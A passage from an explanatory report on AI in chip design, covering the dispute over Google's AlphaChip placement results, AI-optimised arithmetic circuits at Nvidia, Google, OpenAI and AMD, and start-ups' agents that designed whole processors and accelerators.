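Goldie and colleagues also say that the critics used too little computation. The 2023 tests used 26 programs to collect experience, compared with Google's 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. The updated tests used 256 collectors, still with 8 GPUs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers as evidence that more collectors only speed up training and that 8 GPUs are enough for a good result. They also reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on Google's version of Ariane, where lower is better and the best result in Google's public repository was 0.787, so it is hard to argue that they ran the system badly on that block.

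The next complaint is that the critics stopped training before the system had finished learning. In the updated study, they doubled the suggested number of training rounds from 200 to 400 and repeated failed runs on the larger designs up to twice. They also found that one run could learn while another, with identical settings on the same machine, did not. An engineer using AlphaChip may therefore need several attempts, which adds to its already long running times.

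Finally, the 2023 tests used designs for old 45- and 12-nanometre processes, whereas Google's chips use 7 nanometres or less, where wires become congested sooner. The updated study adds Google's 7-nanometre Ariane and an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Cheng and colleagues overstate the result when they say this leaves no gap, because nobody manufactures TPUs in the academic process and Google's Ariane file lacks the timing data for a full comparison.

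They also chose to test AlphaChip without DREAMPlace, a newer program for placing standard cells that Google now recommends. This was reasonable for checking the claims of the *Nature* paper, but it means the results don't show how good Google's current version is.

### Were Google's baselines too weak?

Google's claim that AlphaChip beat annealing depends on how good the annealing was. Cheng and colleagues wrote a stronger version that runs 80 searches in parallel. At regular intervals, the program replaces the weaker searches with copies of the best eight. Cheng's team also tested RePlAce, layouts by human experts, and a commercial placer from the EDA company Cadence. Versions of the Cadence placer were on sale before the *Nature* paper appeared.

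They placed three open-source designs in each of three manufacturing processes, for nine cases in total, and routed every layout with a commercial tool. The results below are for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in the 7-nanometre process. The timing column shows the total amount by which signals arrive late across the whole block.

| Method | Routed wire (m) | Total timing violation (ns) | Running time (hours) |
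|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's placer | 6.10 | 240 | 0.7 |
| Human experts | 6.52 | 357 | under 12 |

AlphaChip is worst in every column, but BlackParrot was one of the designs it handled less well. On Ariane in the same process, AlphaChip's wires were 20% longer than those of Cadence's placer, but its total timing violation was smaller, 105 nanoseconds against 146.

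Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, although AlphaChip often had better timing. On the two larger designs, the human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

AlphaChip's long running times matter less than its failure, in most of these tests, to produce a better layout. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, its 64 hours on BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process cost about $2,100, and the annealing run cost about $36. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on masks would happily pay the difference for a better layout.

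Goldie and colleagues objected to the comparison with commercial software in the 2023 tests, because the software's code is secret and may have borrowed from AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues have since run Cadence's 2019 and 2020 versions on Ariane, and the results were much like those of the later version. In any case, a company choosing a tool only needs to know which layout is better.

### Does the score reward good layouts?

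AlphaChip's reward is based on a proxy cost, an estimate of layout quality, so it can learn only what that estimate measures. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up from Google and the University of Texas at Austin, reported that the shortcuts in the original estimate saved much time without significantly harming the feedback. Critics, including Cheng and colleagues, disagree. Cheng's team took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and compared their order by proxy cost with their order after full routing. The correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and only 0.09 for total timing violation.

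Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this test that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, and that the critics had left out the layouts with high costs. The second objection has some merit, because a score that separates bad layouts from good ones can look useless when all the layouts are good. But an engineer who wants to beat a strong team has to choose among good layouts, and the proxy cost is almost useless for predicting their timing. On BlackParrot, the human layout had a proxy cost of 1.186 and AlphaChip's had 0.908, so AlphaChip's lower score should have meant a better layout. After routing, the human layout had 27% less wire and about a quarter of AlphaChip's timing violation.

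*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, found the same weakness across the field. It tested six AI placement methods through the complete design process, and their intermediate scores often failed to match the final power, performance and area.

The critics appear to have been wrong in one suspicion, that a rough layout from a commercial tool gave AlphaChip hidden help. AlphaChip's preparation step used the layout to group the standard cells, and the 2023 tests suggested that this reduced wire length by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed the layout and saw no loss. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on the newer version and also found that the layout made little difference.

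### Reproducibility, misconduct claims and *Nature*'s review

Google's *Nature* results came mostly from confidential TPU blocks, so nobody outside Google can repeat them exactly. Goldie and colleagues say that the public code reproduces the method in full, and that a second team at Google replicated the results before the code was released. They also accuse the San Diego team of withholding files that others would need to repeat the 2023 tests.

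Cheng and colleagues reply that Google provides two important parts of the program only in compiled form, which outsiders can run but not read. They have since published their own data and scripts, and other researchers have replicated their annealing results. As of November 2025, they knew of no published case in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* claims.

Markov went further and alleged cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. Goldie and colleagues deny all of it and say he offers no evidence. Citing a court declaration, they add that a whistleblower at Google who suspected fraud told a company investigator that he had no evidence of it.

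*Nature* also investigated. Goldie and colleagues say the journal attached an editor's note to their paper in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. They say an editor told them in April 2024 that little needed correcting. In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum with more detail on the method. This counts against the allegations of misconduct, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaChip is the better tool, because a paper can report its experiments honestly and still compare its method with a weak alternative.

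### Newer placers and commercial optimisers

AlphaChip prompted a great deal of research, even among people its results did not persuade. Lai and colleagues built a system that processes the layout as an image, and reported that it used 60–90% less wire than recent methods. Cheng and colleagues complain that papers in this area test on old contest designs and leave out the results after routing, so such figures may not carry over to real chips.

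Recent work moves away from AlphaChip's original method. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes systems that combine reinforcement learning with tree search, or that refine an existing layout instead of starting with an empty grid. Its own method uses evolutionary search, which is closer to annealing. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* keeps reinforcement learning but proposes to infer the reward from expert layouts. That approach would suit cases like BlackParrot, where the experts evidently knew something that the proxy cost left out.

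Unlike AlphaChip, commercial optimisers such as Synopsys's DSO.ai leave placement to the ordinary tools and search for better settings for them, running the design process repeatedly and learning from each result. Scoring these results is much closer to measuring the real goal than AlphaChip's proxy cost is, but each attempt takes far longer. Synopsys's figures for DSO.ai's benefits are hard to check because, according to Goldie and colleagues, standard licences for commercial tools forbid customers to publish comparisons. Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed some of their rules since 2022, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish their scripts.

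### Why Google's record and the public tests differ

Google gives a specific account of using AlphaChip in production, and there is little reason to doubt it. Markov suggested that Google might be putting inferior layouts into TPUs to support its research paper. As Goldie and colleagues say, that would be a strange way to treat a multi-billion-dollar project. They recall that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the system. The engineers then used it for more blocks in each generation.

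Both sides' results could be correct. Google trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs and then uses it to lay out their successors, which may closely resemble them. In the public tests, AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks but had to lay out general-purpose processors. Google's engineers can also compare AlphaChip's layout with their own and use whichever is better. If they do, AlphaChip will compare well on the blocks where they adopt it, and it will be useful to them even if their own layouts are better on many others.

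Google's figures and the public tests also use different baselines. The figures for v5e and later chips compare AlphaChip with the TPU team's layouts, whereas AlphaChip's worst losses in public tests were to Cadence's placer. Goldie and colleagues do report one blind comparison with commercial tools, from May 2020, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat the other on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, but Google ran the study itself, did not name the tools, and has not released the layouts.

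AlphaChip has therefore not been shown to beat the best conventional tools on TPUs, and the evidence from public designs now suggests that it does not. The relevant comparison for the hardware loop is between the TPUs Google built and those its engineers would have built with a good commercial placer. Only Google has the TPU blocks needed for that comparison, and both AlphaChip and the commercial tools have changed since 2020.

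## AI-designed arithmetic circuits in Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and AMD chips

AlphaChip decides where a circuit's parts go without changing the circuit. Chip companies also use AI to redesign the circuits, especially the adders and multipliers that do an accelerator's arithmetic. Nvidia and OpenAI have manufactured chips with AI-designed circuits, Google has included one in a TPU design, and AMD has sent some to be manufactured.

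These claims are easier to check than AlphaChip's in one respect, because software can prove that a new circuit computes exactly what the old one did. It is harder to find out how much the new circuit saves and whether engineers would have found the same saving. The companies mostly publish percentages and keep the circuits secret.

### How an AI system improves a circuit

The search starts from a working circuit written in register-transfer level (RTL) code. An AI system proposes a rewrite, and a checker proves, or at least tests, that its outputs match the original's. If they match, a synthesis tool measures the new circuit's power, performance and area (PPA). The AI system receives the measurements and proposes another rewrite.

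Some rewrites make two operations share one adder, which works if they never use it in the same clock cycle. Others remove bits that can't affect the result. A third kind moves work from one clock cycle to another, as in the 8-bit multiplier described earlier.

When a multiplier can't finish within one clock cycle, engineers can pipeline it by splitting it in two with a row of registers, which hold the intermediate results until the next cycle begins. The example uses a four-layer Dadda tree. In the interview *Inside an AI Chip*, Reiner Pope of the chip company MatX calls Dadda trees the standard for area-efficient multipliers. Each layer passes on fewer bits than it receives, so registers placed further down store fewer bits.

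In this example, an AND gate takes one unit of time, each layer of the tree takes two, and the final adder takes six. The slower half of the circuit sets the shortest possible clock cycle.

| Registers placed after | Bits to store | Time before registers | Time after registers | Shortest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 64 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Layer 1 | 61 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Layer 2 | 49 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
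| Layer 3 | 40 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Layer 4 | 29 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

If the original design has its registers after layer 2, moving them to the bottom of the tree shortens the cycle from 10 units to 9 and saves 20 one-bit registers. That is a large saving, because a one-bit register in a typical cell library takes up about as much room as a full adder, and this tree has only 35 full adders. Putting the registers after layer 3 would allow a cycle of 8 units but would need 11 more registers. The better choice depends on how fast the rest of the chip runs.

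The rewritten multiplier still takes two cycles, so a simulator can compare the old and new versions on every pair of inputs. A rewrite that changes the number of cycles needs more care, because the surrounding circuits read the result on a particular cycle.

Synthesis tools can already move registers automatically (retiming), so an AI system that found this rewrite might add nothing to the finished chip. It is useful only if it finds savings that the tools miss.

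### Nvidia's adders

Nvidia's researchers made the first well-documented attempt. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, used reinforcement learning to design adders from scratch.

To add two binary numbers, a circuit has to work out which columns receive a carry. The simplest adder goes from right to left, as people do on paper, and each column waits for the one before it. Designers can speed this up because any group of neighbouring columns either creates a carry, passes one along or stops it. A small piece of logic can work out what a larger group does from what its two neighbouring parts do, and how the columns are grouped doesn't affect the result.

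With four columns, the slow method uses three of these combining steps, one after another. A faster adder combines columns 3 and 2 while it combines columns 1 and 0, then joins the two results. It takes up more area because it needs a fourth step to work out the carry for the column in between, but it finishes in the time of two steps instead of three.

A 32-bit adder has 465 places where a designer may include or leave out such a step. That gives 2^465, or about 10^140, combinations, though not all of them make a working adder.

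PrefixRL starts with either the adder with the fewest steps or one with the shortest chain of steps. It then adds or deletes one step at a time. After each edit, a repair procedure puts back anything the remaining steps depend on, so every circuit in the search is a correct adder. Synthesis measures the area and delay, and the reward is how much each has fallen. A neural network learns to predict how much each possible edit will eventually reduce area and delay. Roy and colleagues trained versions with 15 different weightings of area against delay, to get adders for different needs.

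PrefixRL took about 36 seconds to score one 64-bit adder by synthesis, and training needed at least 100,000 edits. Scoring them one after another would have taken about six weeks, so PrefixRL ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel. The paper also tried training with a quick formula in place of synthesis. The resulting adders scored better on the formula than those from simulated annealing, but became much worse once a synthesis tool had processed them. Training on synthesis results was slower but avoided this problem. Critics found a similar weakness in AlphaChip's proxy cost.

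At equal delay, PrefixRL's 32-bit adders took up to 16.0% less area than the best earlier designs, and its 64-bit adders up to 30.2% less. Typical savings were smaller. Some of its adders also beat a commercial tool's adders in an industrial 8-nanometre cell library, although PrefixRL had trained only with open-source tools and an older library.

Roy and colleagues left power out of the reward because simulating it took too much computation. They also assumed that all the input bits arrive at the same time. In a multiplier, the middle columns of the tree finish last, so the adder that performs best on its own may not be the best one to use there.

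In a post about PrefixRL, Nvidia says its Hopper GPU design contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. These are copies of small circuits. One adder in the post has an area of 31.4 square micrometres, and 13,000 circuits of that size would cover about 0.4 square millimetres, or roughly 0.05% of Hopper's largest chip. Some of the circuits may be bigger than that adder, and Nvidia has not said how much area or power they save in total.

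AI developers trained many large language models on Hopper GPUs, so AI-designed circuits have helped train AI for several years. Judging by these numbers, the circuits are very unlikely to have made a noticeable difference to that training. Nvidia has kept using the approach, and *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists arithmetic circuit design as one of five stages at which the company now uses AI.

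### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU

PrefixRL can only design circuits that fit its grid of combining steps. RTL is text, so a language model can in principle rewrite any circuit, but it can also introduce errors that PrefixRL's repair procedure prevents, so a checker has to catch them.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for this kind of search. The ArchAgent cache experiments are also built on this system. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. AlphaEvolve picks a version from its database and shows it to a Gemini language model, along with other good versions and their scores. The model replies with edits to particular lines. The evaluator then runs the edited program, and promising versions go into the database, where AlphaEvolve can pick them for further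 edits.

AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate fewer, better ideas. Its database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. The researchers told SiliconANGLE (2025) that because the models can respond to feedback, they produce programs that differ substantially from the first ones in how they are written and what they do.

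Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. It proposed a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, if a sum can never exceed 1,000, ten bits are enough to hold it, and a twelve-bit version wastes two registers and the logic that feeds them. Google DeepMind (2025) says that the rewrite had to pass robust verification and that engineers integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

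AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU circuit made the source code cleaner, but the finished chip would probably have been just as small without it. Novikov and colleagues call the change simple and acknowledge that synthesis tools independently caught the same improvement later in the design process. The result still showed that a language model could safely edit a production circuit, which was new at the time.

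Google has since made larger claims. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says engineers regularly use the system to optimise the next generation of TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. That doesn't sound like the simple removal of spare bits, so he may mean a later circuit. Google Cloud also mentions more than one circuit. None of these accounts gives the area, power or delay saved.

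### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI has published more numbers than Google. They come from its first chip, an inference accelerator called Jalapeño. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into chips. The two announced their partnership in October 2025, after about 18 months of working together, and OpenAI showed the chip in June 2026.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained on the company's podcast (2025) why it decided to build a chip. He said OpenAI told chip start-ups from 2017 what future models would need, but many didn't listen. He said it also saw workloads that existing chips served badly. When the companies announced the partnership, OpenAI said that designing its own chip would let it build what it had learned from its models directly into the hardware.

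OpenAI designed the accelerator, its memory system and the network that connects the chips, with a team that averaged fewer than 100 people, according to Infobae. Broadcom mainly handled physical design and manufacturing. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did the core design. In its June announcement, OpenAI said its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process".

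The models helped mostly with the early stages of the design. Infobae reports that they helped much less with routing, layout and other late stages, and that Broadcom did much of that later work with its own methods. Engineers supervised the models and made the final decisions.

The models helped early on partly because OpenAI's engineers described parts of the chip using XLS, an open-source design tool that began at Google. Engineers write a circuit in a language similar to ordinary programming languages, and XLS converts it into Verilog. Language models have been trained on far more ordinary code than Verilog. XLS can also place the pipeline registers, so a model can try a different number of clock cycles without rewriting the circuit.

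OpenAI started with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025. Infobae reports that by the end of the project the company was using early versions of GPT-6 Astra that could edit Verilog directly and came close to running some design tools without help. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers the company's talk at the annual chip conference, reports that engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Late changes are normally risky because the design must be verified again after each one, so quick checks on small circuits were probably as important as the models' suggestions. Going from first RTL to tape-out took about nine months.

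The circuit savings are in the matrix unit and the vector unit. The matrix unit, a systolic array, does the large matrix multiplications. The vector unit, also called the SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") unit, applies one operation to many numbers at once and does most of the remaining arithmetic.

OpenAI estimates in a November 2026 post that its models' changes reduced the standard-cell area of the vector unit by about 13% and that of the matrix unit by about 10%. In the vector unit, the models changed the adders and multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and the logic that combines many numbers into one. They also tried other ways of dividing the work among pipeline stages, and found hardware that operations could share and intermediate results that didn't need storing.

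The post also describes two redesigned circuits in the matrix unit, an adder and a multiplier. Each uses about 15% less cell area than the old version. The adder still takes two cycles, but the multiplier takes one instead of two.

The multiplier is the more surprising of the two, because faster circuits usually need more area. In the 8-bit example, removing the registers would save at least 29, but all 15 units of delay would then have to fit into one cycle. Jalapeño runs at 1.7 GHz in OpenAI's labs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so a one-cycle multiplier has to finish in less than 0.6 nanoseconds. Either the model found much better logic, or the original engineers had used two cycles when one was nearly enough. The second explanation would make the gain less impressive, though the chip benefits equally. OpenAI hasn't published the circuit, so outsiders can't tell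 which is right.

### Why OpenAI's figures differ

OpenAI had given different numbers at Hot Chips in August 2026. Tom's Hardware reported them as comparisons with human baselines. BF16, FP4 and FP32 are number formats with 16, 4 and 32 bits, and an accumulator is the circuit that keeps a running sum.

| Part of Jalapeño | Hot Chips, August 2026 | OpenAI's post, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 10% less area | about 10% less standard-cell area |
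| Vector (SIMD) unit | 8% less area | about 13% less standard-cell area |
| BF16 multiplier | 56% better | not given |
| FP4 dot-product block | 21% better | not given |
| FP32 accumulator | 10% better | not given |
| Multiplier, format not named | not given | about 15% less cell area, one cycle instead of two |
| Adder in the matrix unit | not given | about 15% less cell area, same two cycles |

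The two figures for the vector unit may describe the same saving. Standard-cell area excludes memories, and a vector unit needs a lot of storage close to its arithmetic. If standard cells fill 62% of the unit, a 13% cut in their area shrinks the whole unit by 8%. The two measures nearly agree for the systolic array, as this explanation would predict, because a systolic array consists mostly of arithmetic. This is a guess, and OpenAI may also have measured at different stages of the design or added savings it had not counted in August.

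It is unclear from the Hot Chips reports whether the 56% improvement in the BF16 multiplier was in area, power, delay or some combination. It may have been in area multiplied by cycles. If the multiplier in the November post takes 85% of the old area and half the cycles, that product is 42.5% of the old value, an improvement of 57.5%. This is close to 56%, but OpenAI hasn't said that the two figures describe the same circuit.

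A large gain in one circuit is compatible with a 10% gain in the whole unit, because each circuit counts only in proportion to its size:

saving in the unit = sum of (circuit's share of the unit × saving in that circuit)

For example, if the FP4 dot-product blocks filled half the matrix unit and shrank by 21%, and nothing else changed, the unit would shrink by 10.5%. A BF16 multiplier that shrank by 56% but filled only 2% of the unit would add just over one percentage point to that reduction.

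The figures for whole units are therefore the best guide to how much the chip gained, but Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI verbessert Jalapeño und AMDs kommende Prozessoren* points out that even these cover only part of the chip.

### AMD's GPU blocks

OpenAI's first chip may have been easy to improve because its engineers had little time to refine it. AMD has refined its GPUs over many generations, so further savings in them should be harder to find.

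OpenAI's models improved the power, performance and area (PPA) of blocks in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14%, compared with what OpenAI calls "heavily optimized baselines". The models rewrote the SystemVerilog code, then used Synopsys tools to verify that each block behaved as before and to evaluate its PPA. According to OpenAI, the models can rewrite circuits that control operations or move data as well as those that calculate. If so, the method now works on a much wider range of circuits than PrefixRL's adders. AMD also verified gains of less than 10% in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

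AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and has added others to the production files for future versions. This is good evidence that the rewrites are correct and worth having. A faulty rewrite could force AMD to pay for a second set of masks, so its engineers had good reason to reject changes they didn't trust. AMD's adoption of the changes is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, since a company might accept a free saving of 1% as readily as one of 14%.

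The 14% figure is also a best case. OpenAI doesn't give an average for the blocks it worked on or say how many of them hardly improved. Hardwareluxx adds that the companies don't name the GPU or CPU generations involved, and that a 14% gain in a block's PPA doesn't make the whole GPU 14% faster.

OpenAI describes the result as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. If that is taken literally, the blocks improved at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. Neither company has said how it measured a normal year of progress or how many engineers would have worked on these blocks in that year. The pace may not last, because the first search with a new tool can yield savings that engineers had noticed but never had time to make.

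### Would engineers have found the same savings?

Brockman's account on the podcast suggests this is roughly what happened with Jalapeño. He said the models started from components "that humans have already optimized" and still achieved "massive area reductions". But he didn't think any of the changes were beyond human designers. When OpenAI's experts looked at one afterwards, they usually said it had been on their list, behind some 20 other things that would have taken another month.

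He also recalled that the team, on a deadline with Broadcom, chose to let the model keep optimising until time ran out instead of stopping to study what it had found.

So the models mainly saved time. Without AI, a team with the same deadline would have shipped larger circuits, but with a few more months it might have found much of the same reduction in size. This matters for the hardware loop because a tool that makes known improvements sooner will run short of them unless it also learns to find new ones. Brockman was speaking in October 2025, and later models may have gone further. Dean's description of a counterintuitive circuit suggests that Google's model might have, but nobody has published the circuit, so engineers can't assess it.

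It isn't clear how good the human designs were, either. Brockman calls them optimised, and ServeTheHome reports a "human baseline". But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs, write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that the AI-assisted blocks improved timing and power over the "initial blocks", which could be finished designs or first drafts that engineers would have improved anyway. They also note that OpenAI didn't specify the manufacturing process, voltage and temperature for its comparison. Both versions need testing under the same conditions because a circuit runs faster at a higher voltage, for instance.

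Another problem with AMD's figure is that PPA combines three quantities. A 14% improvement could mean 14% less area at the same power and speed, or 14% less power in the same area. It could also mean a 5% reduction in each of power, area and delay, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.86. The difference matters to AMD because less area allows more circuits on each chip, while less power is most valuable to customers whose data centres are short of electricity.

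OpenAI says Jalapeño's savings were "silicon proven" in tests of the first chips. A working chip is good evidence that the redesigned circuits compute correctly at full speed, which simulation can't fully guarantee. But OpenAI never manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits, so the claim that the new ones are 10% smaller has to come from comparing design files, and the power comparison from simulating both versions.

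A fair test would give two teams of similar skill the same RTL, EDA tools and number of weeks, and let only one of them use the model. The teams would report the area, power and delay of every block after layout, including the blocks that didn't improve. They would also report what the model's computation cost, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed for Jalapeño or for AMD's chips. None of the four companies has published such a test. PrefixRL comes closest, since Roy and colleagues described their method in full, named the designs they compared it with and used open-source tools that anyone can run. However, they compared their adders with those from earlier algorithms and a commercial tool, not with new designs from a team of engineers trying to beat them.

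## How far AI agents can design a whole chip

AI models shrank Jalapeño's multipliers, but people had planned the chip and Broadcom did most of the layout. In 2026 two start-ups reported AI systems that did far more of the design work. Verkor's system designed a small processor from a 219-word description in 12 hours, and Architect Labs' system designed an AI accelerator in under two weeks. Neither company had manufactured its chip when it announced the design, so the evidence comes from simulations and FPGAs.

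### Degrees of autonomy

With the least freedom, an AI system optimises one step that engineers give it, as Google's AlphaChip does when it places macros. An assistant handles more varied requests, such as drafting RTL or explaining an error report, but an engineer checks each answer and decides what to do next. An agent runs the EDA tools itself, reads their reports and edits the design, repeating these steps until the design meets its targets. An AI system with the most freedom also chooses the architecture, including how many multipliers the chip has and how data reaches them.

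Commercial tools of the early 2020s mostly optimised single steps. Tom's Hardware reports that the newest ones are beginning to run several tools in sequence, while people still define the architecture. In research, too, among 46 language-model systems that Youngman and colleagues surveyed, those that revise a design using feedback from tools now outnumber those that write it in one pass. Few systems choose their own next step.

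Some research systems choose an architecture by comparing candidates in a simulator, but never produce a circuit.

### VerCore, a processor from 219 words

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how Verkor's agent of the same name designed VerCore, a processor core for RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor understands. The 219-word description given to the agent specified a five-stage pipeline, in which the core works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It also set a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. Within those limits, the agent had to score as high as it could on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors.

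The agent also had open-source layout tools and Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave. It wrote a design proposal, reviewed it cycle by cycle, and then wrote each module with a testbench. Next it ran test programs on both the simulated core and Spike, and compared what each wrote to its registers.

In one test, VerCore's third write went to register 5 instead of register 2. The agent traced the fault to a jump instruction. By the time the core had computed the jump's target, it had already fetched the next instruction in line, and it executed that instruction when it should have discarded it. The agent found the faulty discard logic, fixed the RTL and ran the test again.

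Once the core passed, the agent used timing reports to speed it up. Without being told to, it produced complete layouts of versions that lose one cycle when a program branches and versions that lose two, and found that the one-cycle version could run fast enough. It also designed its own four-stage multiplier.

VerCore runs at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark, which Krishna and his co-authors compare to the score of a low-end Intel laptop processor sold in 2011. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the score comes from simulation and the layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Without its caches, VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometres, and the largest chip in Nvidia's Hopper GPU has about 290,000 times that area. The difference in area exaggerates how much harder the GPU is to design, because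 a GPU repeats the same blocks many times, but a GPU also has memory systems and networks that VerCore lacks.

Some people in the industry objected that the models may have seen open-source RISC-V cores in training. *Design Conductor 2.0*, the next paper by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), rejects the objection, but five-stage processors are standard textbook material. VerCore is good evidence that an agent can take a familiar design from description to layout, but much weaker evidence that an agent can invent a new one.

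### VerTQ, a design with nothing to copy

Verkor's next project answered this objection better. Krishna and colleagues gave a rebuilt agent, running on models from April 2026, a task for which they knew of no existing hardware. Google had recently publicised TurboQuant, a mathematical method for compressing the KV cache, the working memory a language model keeps of the text so far. Verkor asked the agent to design a circuit, VerTQ, that compresses the cache and performs the attention calculations that use it.

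The instructions were about a page long and left most of the architecture open. In 80 hours, the agent planned the circuit, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the simulated hardware to software that runs language models, and laid out the design for an FPGA at 125 MHz. The version with eight attention units contains 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units. The FPGA consists of four pieces of silicon with slow connections between them, so the agent fitted the design into three and minimized the signals crossing between them.

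Designing VerTQ cost 12 times as much in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, as designing VerCore. Verification and timing took the largest shares. The agent found a bug it had made in a circuit that calculates exponentials, and replaced an approximation that was too inaccurate for some inputs with a more precise formula.

Verkor tested VerTQ with data from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but had few servers for simulation. The test that covered all 36 of the model's layers used a context of only 64 tokens, far shorter than a real conversation. The agent was also instructed to leave out all error handling, which is reasonable in a demonstration, but a commercial chip has to handle incorrect inputs.

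### Redwood, an accelerator on an FPGA

In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, a complete accelerator that runs language models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), the company's AI system then produced the performance model, RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels without human help.

Redwood runs on an FPGA, while VerCore had not yet run on physical hardware when Verkor announced it. An FPGA runs a design far faster than a simulator does, so engineers can try whole language models on it and find faults that short simulations miss. But an FPGA has its own wiring and power supply, so it can't show whether a manufactured Redwood would meet its timing or power targets. Architect Labs still has to do Redwood's physical design. VerCore got further with that step, although only with an academic process.

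The headline claim for Redwood, a chip that doesn't exist yet, is that it delivers 1.75 times the throughput and 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the underlying numbers for the language model Qwen3 0.6B.

| | Redwood on an FPGA, measured | Redwood at 8 nm, projected | Jetson Orin Nano |
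|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 250 MHz | not given | 1,020 MHz |
| Tokens per second | 12.1 | 49 | 28 |
| Power | not given | 1.335 W | 2.59 W |

The existing version of Redwood, which runs on an FPGA, is less than half as fast as the Jetson. Architect Labs calibrated its projection with measurements from the FPGA, according to *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026). It may have simply assumed that Redwood's speed would rise in proportion to its clock speed. At the Jetson's clock speed, Redwood would then produce 12.1 × 1,020/250 = 49.4 tokens per second.

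A custom chip should run much faster than an FPGA, so the projected clock is plausible, but it is less certain that the memory can keep up. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's 0.6 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, generating 12.1 tokens per second requires reading about 7 gigabytes per second, and 49 tokens per second requires about 29. A faster clock doesn't make the memory deliver four times as much data. The rival will also have changed by then. Buntz reports that Nvidia plans to release the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current Nano Super.

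Architect Labs also says that its system can rebuild, re-verify and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours of a specification change. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, includes an exception for whole-chip runs, which take as long as the EDA tools need. Once AI has done the engineers' work on a large accelerator, running these tools could therefore take up most of the remaining time.

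### When a model on Redwood worked on Redwood

Architect Labs also tried a small version of the hardware loop. It ran Qwen3 on Redwood, connected the model to its own design system, and used it to look for ways to speed up the operations Redwood was running. The model found several improvements to the circuit timing and the kernels. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement.

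The experiment completed only part of the loop. Qwen3 did not improve, because nobody used the better hardware to train a stronger model. The same Qwen3 on an Nvidia GPU would probably have found much the same improvements. Running the model on Redwood cost the company almost nothing, which could matter if a design system needs to try many ideas. But *Redwood* does not report how much faster the next version became, or whether a larger model on ordinary hardware would have found more improvements.

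### OpenAI's processor tests

Verkor and Architect Labs each chose which designs to report. OpenAI tested its models more systematically, in 9,881 scored runs on two open-source RISC-V cores. The cores were PicoRV32, a compact core for FPGAs, and Ibex, the processor inside the OpenTitan security chip. In one task, the models had to modify a core's RTL to make it faster. In the other, they had to design a core from written requirements and templates for its connections to the rest of the system.

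The score is based on the number of instructions the core can carry out per second:

speed = average instructions per clock cycle × highest clock frequency

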